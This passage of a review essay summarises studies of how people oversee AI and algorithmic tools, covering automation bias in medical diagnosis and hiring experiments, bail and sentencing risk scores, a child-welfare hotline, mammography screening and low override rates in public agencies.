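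An AI tool that detects every case of a disease may still not lead doctors to diagnose it more often. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) had five cardiologists report 200 heart ultrasounds with and without an AI that had found all 100 cases of a severely narrowed aortic valve. The cardiologists diagnosed the condition no more often with the AI's help, but they agreed with one another more, reported faster and were better at referring patients for further investigation. Better referrals might help a patient even if the reported diagnosis is wrong.

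### A heart-sound tool that fails

In most of these experiments, the AI was equally reliable throughout. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a good tool breaks down. The 48 participants were 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. Each read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

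The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations by hand so that they were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. In the last block, the researchers also showed graphs from different recordings than the sounds, as a further clue that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they classified a recording. The others classified it alone first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

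Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, making about 1.9 errors per ten recordings. At most one of those errors can have come from accepting bad advice, so participants must have rejected correct advice nearly once per ten recordings. In the later blocks they did better than the AI alone but worse than people working without it.

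The unaided scores come from the first answers of the group that classified each recording alone before seeing the advice. These answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, which helps to rule out tiredness as an explanation for the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so participants could have been more tired in the later ones, but that should have made their unaided answers worse too.

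In the last block, the right answer was always the opposite of the AI's recommendation, so 58 percent accuracy means that participants overrode 58 percent of its recommendations. Yet only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants evidently rejected many individual recommendations without concluding that the AI was failing. A hospital doctor who did this would protect some of their own patients but would not warn anyone else.

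### Knee scans and the count of misled clinicians

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital tried to count the errors caused by an AI that worked well. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for ruptured ligaments on 200 knee MRI scans, once with the AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The researchers took the correct diagnosis from surgery or, for patients who had no surgery, from a panel of three senior doctors.

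With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. Specialists in sports medicine had little room to improve and went from 96.5 to 98.2 percent, while orthopaedic clinicians without that training went from 79.0 to 95.5. The researchers then compared each clinician's two diagnoses of each scan, which gave 8,000 pairs:

| Diagnosis without AI → with AI | AI right | AI wrong |
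|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Wrong → right | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Right → wrong | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong → wrong | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The study attributed an error to automation bias if the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it but was wrong with it. Clinicians made 290 errors with the AI, and 132 of them (45.5 percent) met this definition.

That percentage makes the AI seem more harmful than it was, because as a tool removes other errors, the ones it causes become a larger share of those left, even if their number stays the same. The AI corrected 833 of the roughly 1,020 errors the clinicians made without it, about six for each error attributed to it. The AI alone was 90.9% accurate (the sum of the left-hand column), which was lower than the accuracy of the clinicians who used it, so this experiment did find synergy. Those clinicians were right on about two-thirds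 of the scans the AI got wrong, and wrong on fewer than one in a hundred of the scans it got right.

Attributing all 132 errors to the AI also assumes that its advice caused each change. People who read a difficult scan twice may give different answers anyway, and the table suggests that this happened. On scans that the AI got wrong, clinicians who had been right without it were wrong with it 24 percent of the time, but those who had been wrong without it were right with it nearly 40 percent of the time. Some of the 132 errors therefore probably came from ordinary inconsistency. To measure how many, the researchers would have needed a group that read the scans twice without the AI.

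Still, the clinicians seem to have judged their own susceptibility poorly. All 20 whom the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, and one said, "The mistakes of the AI are obvious."

### Hiring and lending

Both medical experiments had a right answer for each case, but researchers studying discrimination have to look for patterns across many choices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues did this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

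The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do a timed addition task and play a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. These people served as the applicants for jobs and loans. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, while a "fair" version left both out.

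1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no AI, about a third had the fair AI, and about a third had the generic AI. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people follow the generic AI any less than the fair one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality did not shrink. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men instead and also disadvantaged Italians.

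Yet people did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. But their results also show that a discriminatory tool can still influence reluctant users, because a small effect in the same direction on every choice can change which group is favored.

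One suspected mechanism is selective use, in which people follow advice only when it suits their prejudices. The German and Italian professionals had stated their preferences beforehand, and tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced their choices about as much when they had no AI as when they used either version of it. People still overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants they preferred. The researchers had also feared that a fair AI would give prejudiced users a neutral baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

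The incentives may explain why the warning failed. The professionals' pay, about five euros on average, depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. The generic AI also predicted more accurately than the fair one, at about 91 percent against 85 percent, although the researchers did not test either on separate data. The professionals could therefore lose money by rejecting its advice for the sake of fairness. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. Someone whose job was to prevent discrimination, and who answered to a real applicant, might have behaved differently.

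### Anchoring and deciding first

People who see a number or a suggestion before they form a view often adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. An obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the tool's. The heart-sound experiment used two groups to test this, and Schlicker and colleagues predicted that those who decided first would be better at rejecting bad advice.

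Over the whole experiment the two groups did about equally well, but in the last block the group that decided before seeing the recommendation did worse, with 52 percent right against 65 percent for the other group. Participants who decided first often gave up a correct answer for a recommendation that was always wrong.

Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who saw it second. Those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly. Clinicians who decided first pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the clinicians' answers had influenced it, which would make its analysis less useful as a second opinion.

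*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, with a similar result. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. Schlicker and colleagues note that deciding first may still help preserve skills that people would lose by always relying on a tool, but hour-long experiments can't test that.

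### Expected errors, warnings and training

If anchoring were the main problem, deciding first should have helped more. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants lost confidence in their own judgment. In the group that decided first, participants' confidence in their unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although the answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not fall until the fourth block. They had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

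*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which taught the radiologists to expect few errors, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. Anchoring on the suggestions could also have contributed to these drops, since every reader saw both the reassuring start and the suggestions.

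Telling people that a tool makes mistakes has not been enough to stop it from misleading them. In the knee experiment, clinicians saw examples of wrong diagnoses and a colour display of the AI's confidence, and were warned not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. Its advice still misled them most often when its stated confidence was only 25 percent.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead people even after longer training. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who got ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions. Because all of the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course made the errors less harmful to their scores.

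A more specific warning has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians who had trained in the use of AI. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the ratings came from three other language models, so these physicians in effect had a second tool, and the trial does not show that they became better at finding errors themselves. It also can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the ratings.

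The planted errors make all these results hard to apply to ordinary work. The advice was wrong in half the cases in both the heart-sound and traffic-light experiments. A reviewer needs a much higher ratio of h to f to improve on a tool that is wrong far less often, so someone who did well in the experiment could make decisions worse at work. Rare errors may also be harder to catch, because people stop looking for them.

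### The effort of checking

People may also accept bad advice because checking it takes work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to a tool more as its output gets harder to verify. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's output affected how well they decided. These findings suggest that a heavy workload would make automation bias worse, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would give people the same cases and advice and vary only the time available.

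People can put in less effort with AI advice and still decide better. In the knee experiment, the clinicians without sports-medicine training spent 16.1 seconds on each scan when working alone and 8.9 seconds with the AI, and were much more accurate with it. They were right to spend less time on scans the AI had diagnosed correctly, as long as they could tell which ones those were.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations, which are meant to make AI advice easier to check, helped clinicians who diagnosed hospital patients with a systematically biased AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who was not part of the team, said in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine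 Diagnostic Accuracy* that the explanations had not significantly reduced the harm. With an unbiased AI and explanations, accuracy rose by more than four points.

In *AutoAnalysis*, people with AI advice had a larger gain over people working alone when the advice came with explanations. This fits Jabbour's results if explanations mainly make people more willing to accept advice, which helps when most of the advice is good.

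### Feedback

People cannot easily learn when to trust a tool if they never find out whether its advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice. A caseworker who has used the same tool for two years has had far more opportunity to learn its weaknesses, at least if they find out about mistakes.

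Berger and colleagues estimate synergy at 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI gave explanations, which were associated with a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and a possible gain with it (g = 0.30). People may need to see how often an explanation accompanies a wrong answer before they can use it well.

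This compares experiments that also differed in other ways, and none of them gave feedback to only some of its participants. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine also describe contrary evidence from an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

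Feedback is also much easier to provide in a laboratory. A hospital may learn of a missed diagnosis only years later, and researchers rarely follow decisions for that long. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Another approach is to hide the advice that is most likely to mislead. In the knee study, the researchers identified the range of AI outputs that were more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. They then simulated a third round by replacing the clinicians' diagnoses of those scans with the ones the clinicians had made without the AI. The number of misled diagnoses fell from 132 to 77, but the AI also corrected 27 fewer mistakes. Total errors fell from 290 to 265, a reduction of 8.6 percent. This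 result may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the range using the same diagnoses on which they tested it.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* simulated hiding an AI's doubtful predictions on other tasks and found that this helped when people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, showing people all its predictions worked better, because even the doubtful ones could be better than what people would have decided alone.

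## Evidence from courts, public agencies and clinics

Judges, hotline workers and radiologists make decisions about people before the outcomes are known, and sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the outcome. Researchers have three main kinds of evidence about such decisions. In a randomised trial, reviewers get an automated tool's output for some cases and not for others, so a systematic difference between the two sets of decisions must come from the tool. Observational studies use decisions that a court or agency made anyway. They can cover tens of thousands of cases, but they depend on assumptions about what would have happened if the reviewers had decided differently. Override records alone show little more than how often staff departed from the tool.

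### Outcomes that the decision hides

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person until trial, and on what conditions. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, court data can show the mistake. But the data can't show that the judge was wrong to jail someone, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a record of how they turned out.

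Looking only at released defendants does not solve the problem, because judges did not pick them at random. Suppose two defendants have the same risk score, but one threatened a witness. The judge jails that one and releases the other, who behaves well. An analyst who saw only the released defendant would conclude that people with this score are safe, and that a program could have released both.

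Assuming nothing about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released is more honest, but we learn almost nothing from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* with 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The share of judges who did worse than the city's risk score could be anything from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether all or none of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been rearrested.

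### A trial of risk scores in Wisconsin

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, choose between a signature bond, which costs the arrestee nothing, and cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the scores and recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, this was the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

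Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed how the random assignment gets around the selective labels problem. They count a decision as correct if the judge set bail for someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not have. The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 arrestees, and the judge sees the score only for the second:

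| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 630 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 250 | 230 |

The judge with the score made 10 fewer mistaken releases, which anyone can read from the table. The number of people who got bail needlessly is unknown in both groups. But because chance alone decided who went into which group, both should contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Call that number N. Without the score, N − 600 of them got bail needlessly, and with it N − 630 did. The difference is 30, whatever N is. The score therefore prevented 40 errors per thousand cases, although nobody can say how many errors remain. In general:

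change in errors = change in releases that went badly − change in releases that went well

Here that is −10 − 30 = −40. Someone who thinks needless bail is twice or half as bad as a mistaken release can multiply the last term by 2 or 0.5.

The calculation requires that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. This would not hold if judges told arrestees their scores and this changed how they behaved. The calculation also requires that seeing the score in one case doesn't change the judge's decision in the next. A judge who learned from the scores might decide better without them too, and the trial would then understate the scores' benefit. To reduce this risk, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests.

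Their interim data covered 1,891 cases, around 40 percent of those in the trial. The judge's decisions compared with the PSA's recommendations as follows:

| PSA recommendation → judge's decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond → signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail → signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond → cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail → cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

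The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen them, and in 75.5 percent when the judge had. The recommendations therefore had some influence, but they did not significantly change the error rate, whether the researchers counted missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. The judge also became no better at choosing which recommendations to override.

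### Bounds on the tool alone

The PSA was never used to decide cases by itself in Dane County, but the trial still gives some information about how it would have done. When the PSA's recommendation matches the judge's decision, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When the PSA recommends bail and the judge grants a signature bond, the arrestee's later behaviour shows which was right. The missing information is how arrestees would have behaved on a signature bond in the 89 cases (9.4 percent) where the PSA recommended one and the judge, deciding alone, set bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst possible results for the PSA in such cases. The half of the trial in which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation narrows this range, because the judge granted signature bonds to more of the people for whom the PSA recommended them, so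 more of their outcomes are known.

Even with the gap, the comparison can show whether the PSA or the judge makes more errors. Following the PSA would have meant bail for 195 people to whom the judge, deciding alone, gave signature bonds. If 20 of them went on to commit a violent crime, the PSA would have prevented 20 of the judge's errors and added 175 of its own, a net increase of 155. Even if all 89 people in the gap were harmless, so that the PSA avoided another 89 of the judge's errors, it would still have made 66 more errors than the judge.

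The actual results followed this pattern. The PSA alone would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge, especially for non-white arrestees. Its total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for violent crime, but some of the comparisons for missed hearings and new crimes were inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied how bad they assumed needless bail to be relative to a mistaken release. The judge was clearly better than the PSA at preventing missed hearings if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, and at preventing violence if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. At lower values the results were inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any value.

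Much of this may be due to a strict cut-off rather than poor prediction. The PSA recommended bail in 36 percent of the cases the judge decided alone, and the judge set it in 25 percent. Only 5 percent of arrestees were accused of new violence, so almost any rule that imposes bail on a third of people will make many errors when scored against violence. Llama 3, an older open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. A more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better.

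The researchers also looked for a rule about when to show the judge the recommendation. The best rule they found would show it only for arrestees with several high scores, and would cut the error rate for new crimes by just one percentage point. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and replaces the bounds with an assumption. The researchers recorded everything the judges had in front of them, so they assume that nothing else influenced the decisions. If this holds, they can estimate how well the judge alone, the tool alone and the two together would do.

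### Mammograms in Sweden

The largest trial of a hybrid decision system in medicine had a better result. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, which is standard, or with AI support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI as decision support while reading.

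Hidden outcomes are less of a problem in cancer screening than in bail decisions. When radiologists miss a woman's cancer, she often develops symptoms before her next screening, and doctors then find what is called an interval cancer. Researchers can therefore estimate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the number of interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without.

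The gain came without an increase in false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that specificity (the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5 percent in both groups. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent less reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance.

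Interval cancers fell by 12 percent, which could be due to chance. The published rates imply about 1.8 interval cancers per thousand women with standard reading and just under 1.6 with AI. If the number had stayed at 1.8, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent, because radiologists found more cancers at screening. About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from extra detections that have not yet been matched by fewer cancers later. These detections may include cancers found years early and cancers that would never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

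The trial compared two complete processes, so it is good evidence that a screening programme can adopt the AI-supported one without losing accuracy. It had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks on the images from the effect of sending the riskiest scans to two people. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader, and scans above a set risk score went to a discussion between radiologists even if neither had flagged them. This process also found more cancers than conventional reading, which suggests that a programme can benefit from an AI without asking radiologists to judge its advice while they read scans.

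### Bail judges compared with the score

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases in one city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges there worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant saw was close to random, which gave the researchers a substitute for a randomised trial. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the defendants the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

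A judge might override the tool because they generally prefer to release more people, not because they misjudge anyone's risk. The researchers therefore set the tool's cut-off so that it would release the same share of defendants as each judge did, for example 85 percent. They then compared how much misconduct, meaning missed hearings and new arrests, each group would have had.

To estimate misconduct under the tool, the researchers needed to know what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They took all defendants with scores below a given cut-off and, for each judge, plotted the rate of misconduct among those released against the share released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's height at that point estimates the rate of misconduct if everyone below the cut-off had been released. Some judges released nearly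 everyone with a low score, so the researchers often did not have to extend the line far.

By this estimate, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with the tool at the same release rates. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. Skill seemed to persist, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

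The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, but that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released. If these figures are accurate, the judges detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. But the second figure has a standard error of one point, so the judges may have chosen about as well as chance. The evidence that judges did worse than the tool is much stronger. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst case for the rest, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

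The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the worse ones, and for similar defendants, so the override rate did not show who was better at overriding, as with reviewers A and B. They seemed to differ in how they used information the tool did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

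Judges may care about things other than the average rate of misconduct, but the law in this city allowed no other aim, and the result was nearly the same when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Some judges might still have put racial fairness first, but those who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer. A more serious limit is that these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. They had little chance to learn anything beyond the information available to the tool, so judges who question defendants at length might do better.

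The finding differs from the one from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool, but the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations at the cut-off the county had chosen, which was harsher than the judge. Angelova and colleagues set the cut-off to be as harsh as each judge, so they compared only how well the tool and the judge ranked defendants by risk. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if officials set its cut-off badly.

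Pressure on judges changed how often they followed advice, with little effect on the quality of their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for a decision, for instance because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if the defendant reoffends.

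### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison to free up space for violent ones. In 2002 it introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences, and recommended an alternative punishment for those who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines how judges used the score.

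They first compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. These two groups should be nearly identical except for the recommendation, provided that officials did not adjust the points to move people across the cut-off. They found no sudden changes in age, criminal record or other characteristics they checked at the cut-off. People just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the recommendation, although they followed it only 44 percent of the time when it favoured an alternative punishment.

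To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in outcomes for eligible offenders with the change for offenders the new score did not cover. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Incarceration did not fall, apparently because judges treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher, which cancelled out their leniency towards low scorers. Reoffending did not fall either. Stevenson and Doleac estimated a rise of about one percentage point in their 2019 paper, but the estimate in their later appendix, 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.5, is too uncertain to count as an increase. In the 2024 journal version, they conclude that there were no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

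Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, more than the 9 points for having been imprisoned five or more times. But judges had long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to after the score was introduced. The likelihood of incarceration for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. The researchers estimate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

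Many of these lenient decisions would count as bad overrides if they were scored by whether the defendant reoffended. But a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves another chance may already know that 19-year-olds reoffend more. Sentencing judges, unlike the bail judges, may lawfully weigh blame and rehabilitation as well as risk. An assessor would first have to decide whether leniency toward young defendants is an error or the kind of judgment that judges are there to make.

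Virginia's score was also not very accurate. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender as riskier 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a far more complex model that used many more facts about each offender, and it reached only 59.1 percent.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, but it had the opposite effect from the one intended. Among people convicted of rape, incarceration fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac think that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient from public backlash, an explanation several judges gave them in interviews.

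### Faulty scores on a child-welfare hotline

Courts rarely know when a tool has made a mistake, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, discovered by accident that its child-welfare tool had made mistakes. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, the tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, a worker could decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

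Staff later discovered that some of the scores had been wrong. Database queries had returned zeros when the true values were not zero, for example for a family's past contact with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly when the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply ignored it.

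The glitch produced errors like those an experimenter might plant, but in real work and without anyone expecting them. The workers were well placed to catch them because they had heard the call and could look up the records the tool had misread. A worker who knew that a family had a long history could see that a low score made no sense.

The study's benchmark is the score the tool should have displayed, not what happened to the child, so it does not show that the workers decided correctly. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Some mismatches arose because the facts of a case had changed since the call, for instance when investigators identified a different person as the abuser. In those cases the original score may have been reasonable at the time.

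People may be better at spotting errors in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. In another study they cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones, which helped to widen the racial gap in detention.

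### Override records in Poland and Spain

Most agencies have only a count of how often staff changed the tool's result, with no trial or recalculated score. These counts can be very low. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. A program chose the category from their answers in an interview, and job-centre staff could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff changed the category in 0.58 percent of cases.

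Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. In 2022 the auditing organisation Eticas reported that officers kept the system's risk level in 95 percent of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or break the terms of release. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with RisCanvi in 3.2 percent of cases.

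As with reviewer B, low override rates like these do not prove rubber-stamping. A perfect reviewer of a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases would override it only 0.5 percent of the time, and reviewers may agree with a tool because they would have reached the same conclusion anyway. The Dane County judge, for example, agreed with the PSA in 70 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation. The override count does not show how often Polish staff would have chosen the program's category on their own. If a blind test showed that they would have done so in 99 percent of cases, their low override rate would be no cause for concern, but if the figure were 60 percent, the program was in effect making the decision.

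Still, staff who change so few results can't have corrected many mistakes. If the Polish program put one person in five in the wrong category, staff fixed fewer than 3 percent of its mistakes, even assuming every change was right. At the same error rate, staff using RisCanvi would have fixed at most 16 percent. Nobody knows the true error rates, and for the Polish program it isn't clear what counts as a wrong category, since that depends on which help would have got someone a job. But it is hard to believe that a short interview could sort people by their job prospects with only one mistake in 200. The Polish figure is therefore good evidence that the human check corrected little, though it doesn't show whether staff were careless, overworked or discouraged from making changes.

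The rules and the data entry also affect how many overrides are recorded. VioGén lets officers raise the risk level but not lower it, so even an excellent officer cannot correct a level that is too high. In all three systems, staff enter or complete the answers the program uses to compute its result. A clerk who disagrees with a category might change an answer instead of overriding the program, and the record would then show agreement.

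A high override rate is not reassuring either, as the bail judges showed. Angelova and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which the managers who most often overrode a job test hired worse employees.

### Field and laboratory compared

In the laboratory, people with AI usually did better than people without it, but the court studies found no such gain. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One likely reason is that the tools in court were weak. Virginia's score was only slightly better than chance at predicting who would reoffend, while the AI in the knee-scan experiment was right about nine times in ten. A judge who has already read a defendant's criminal record also learns little from a score computed from that record.

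The bail study matches the laboratory finding that when an AI decides better than people do, people using it tend to do worse than the AI alone. It also shows that an average can hide a minority who decide better than the tool. Most experiments are too short to identify such people, but researchers can use court records to follow the same judge through hundreds of cases.

Field results on faulty advice are more encouraging than laboratory results, at least in Allegheny County. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had little besides a recording to check the AI's advice against, and many gave up correct answers. The Allegheny hotline workers had the call and the family's records. This difference in information may matter more than whether the decisions were real, since the bail judges also made real decisions but had little beyond the written report, and they mostly overrode the tool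 badly.

Like the knee-scan experiment, the mammography trial showed that doctors can find more disease with a good AI. Unlike most experiments, it also tested changing who looks at which case, so the programme's success did not depend only on each radiologist knowing when to trust the AI.

Experiments and real decisions differ most in what people are trying to achieve. Experimenters tell participants what counts as a right answer and often pay them for giving it. Virginia's judges also weighed youth, blame and the chance of a public outcry, and bail judges elsewhere changed their behaviour before elections. An experiment that rewards correct predictions can show whether judges are able to use a risk score, but not whether they will want to use it in court.

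## What risk assessment under AI law asks about the people who decide

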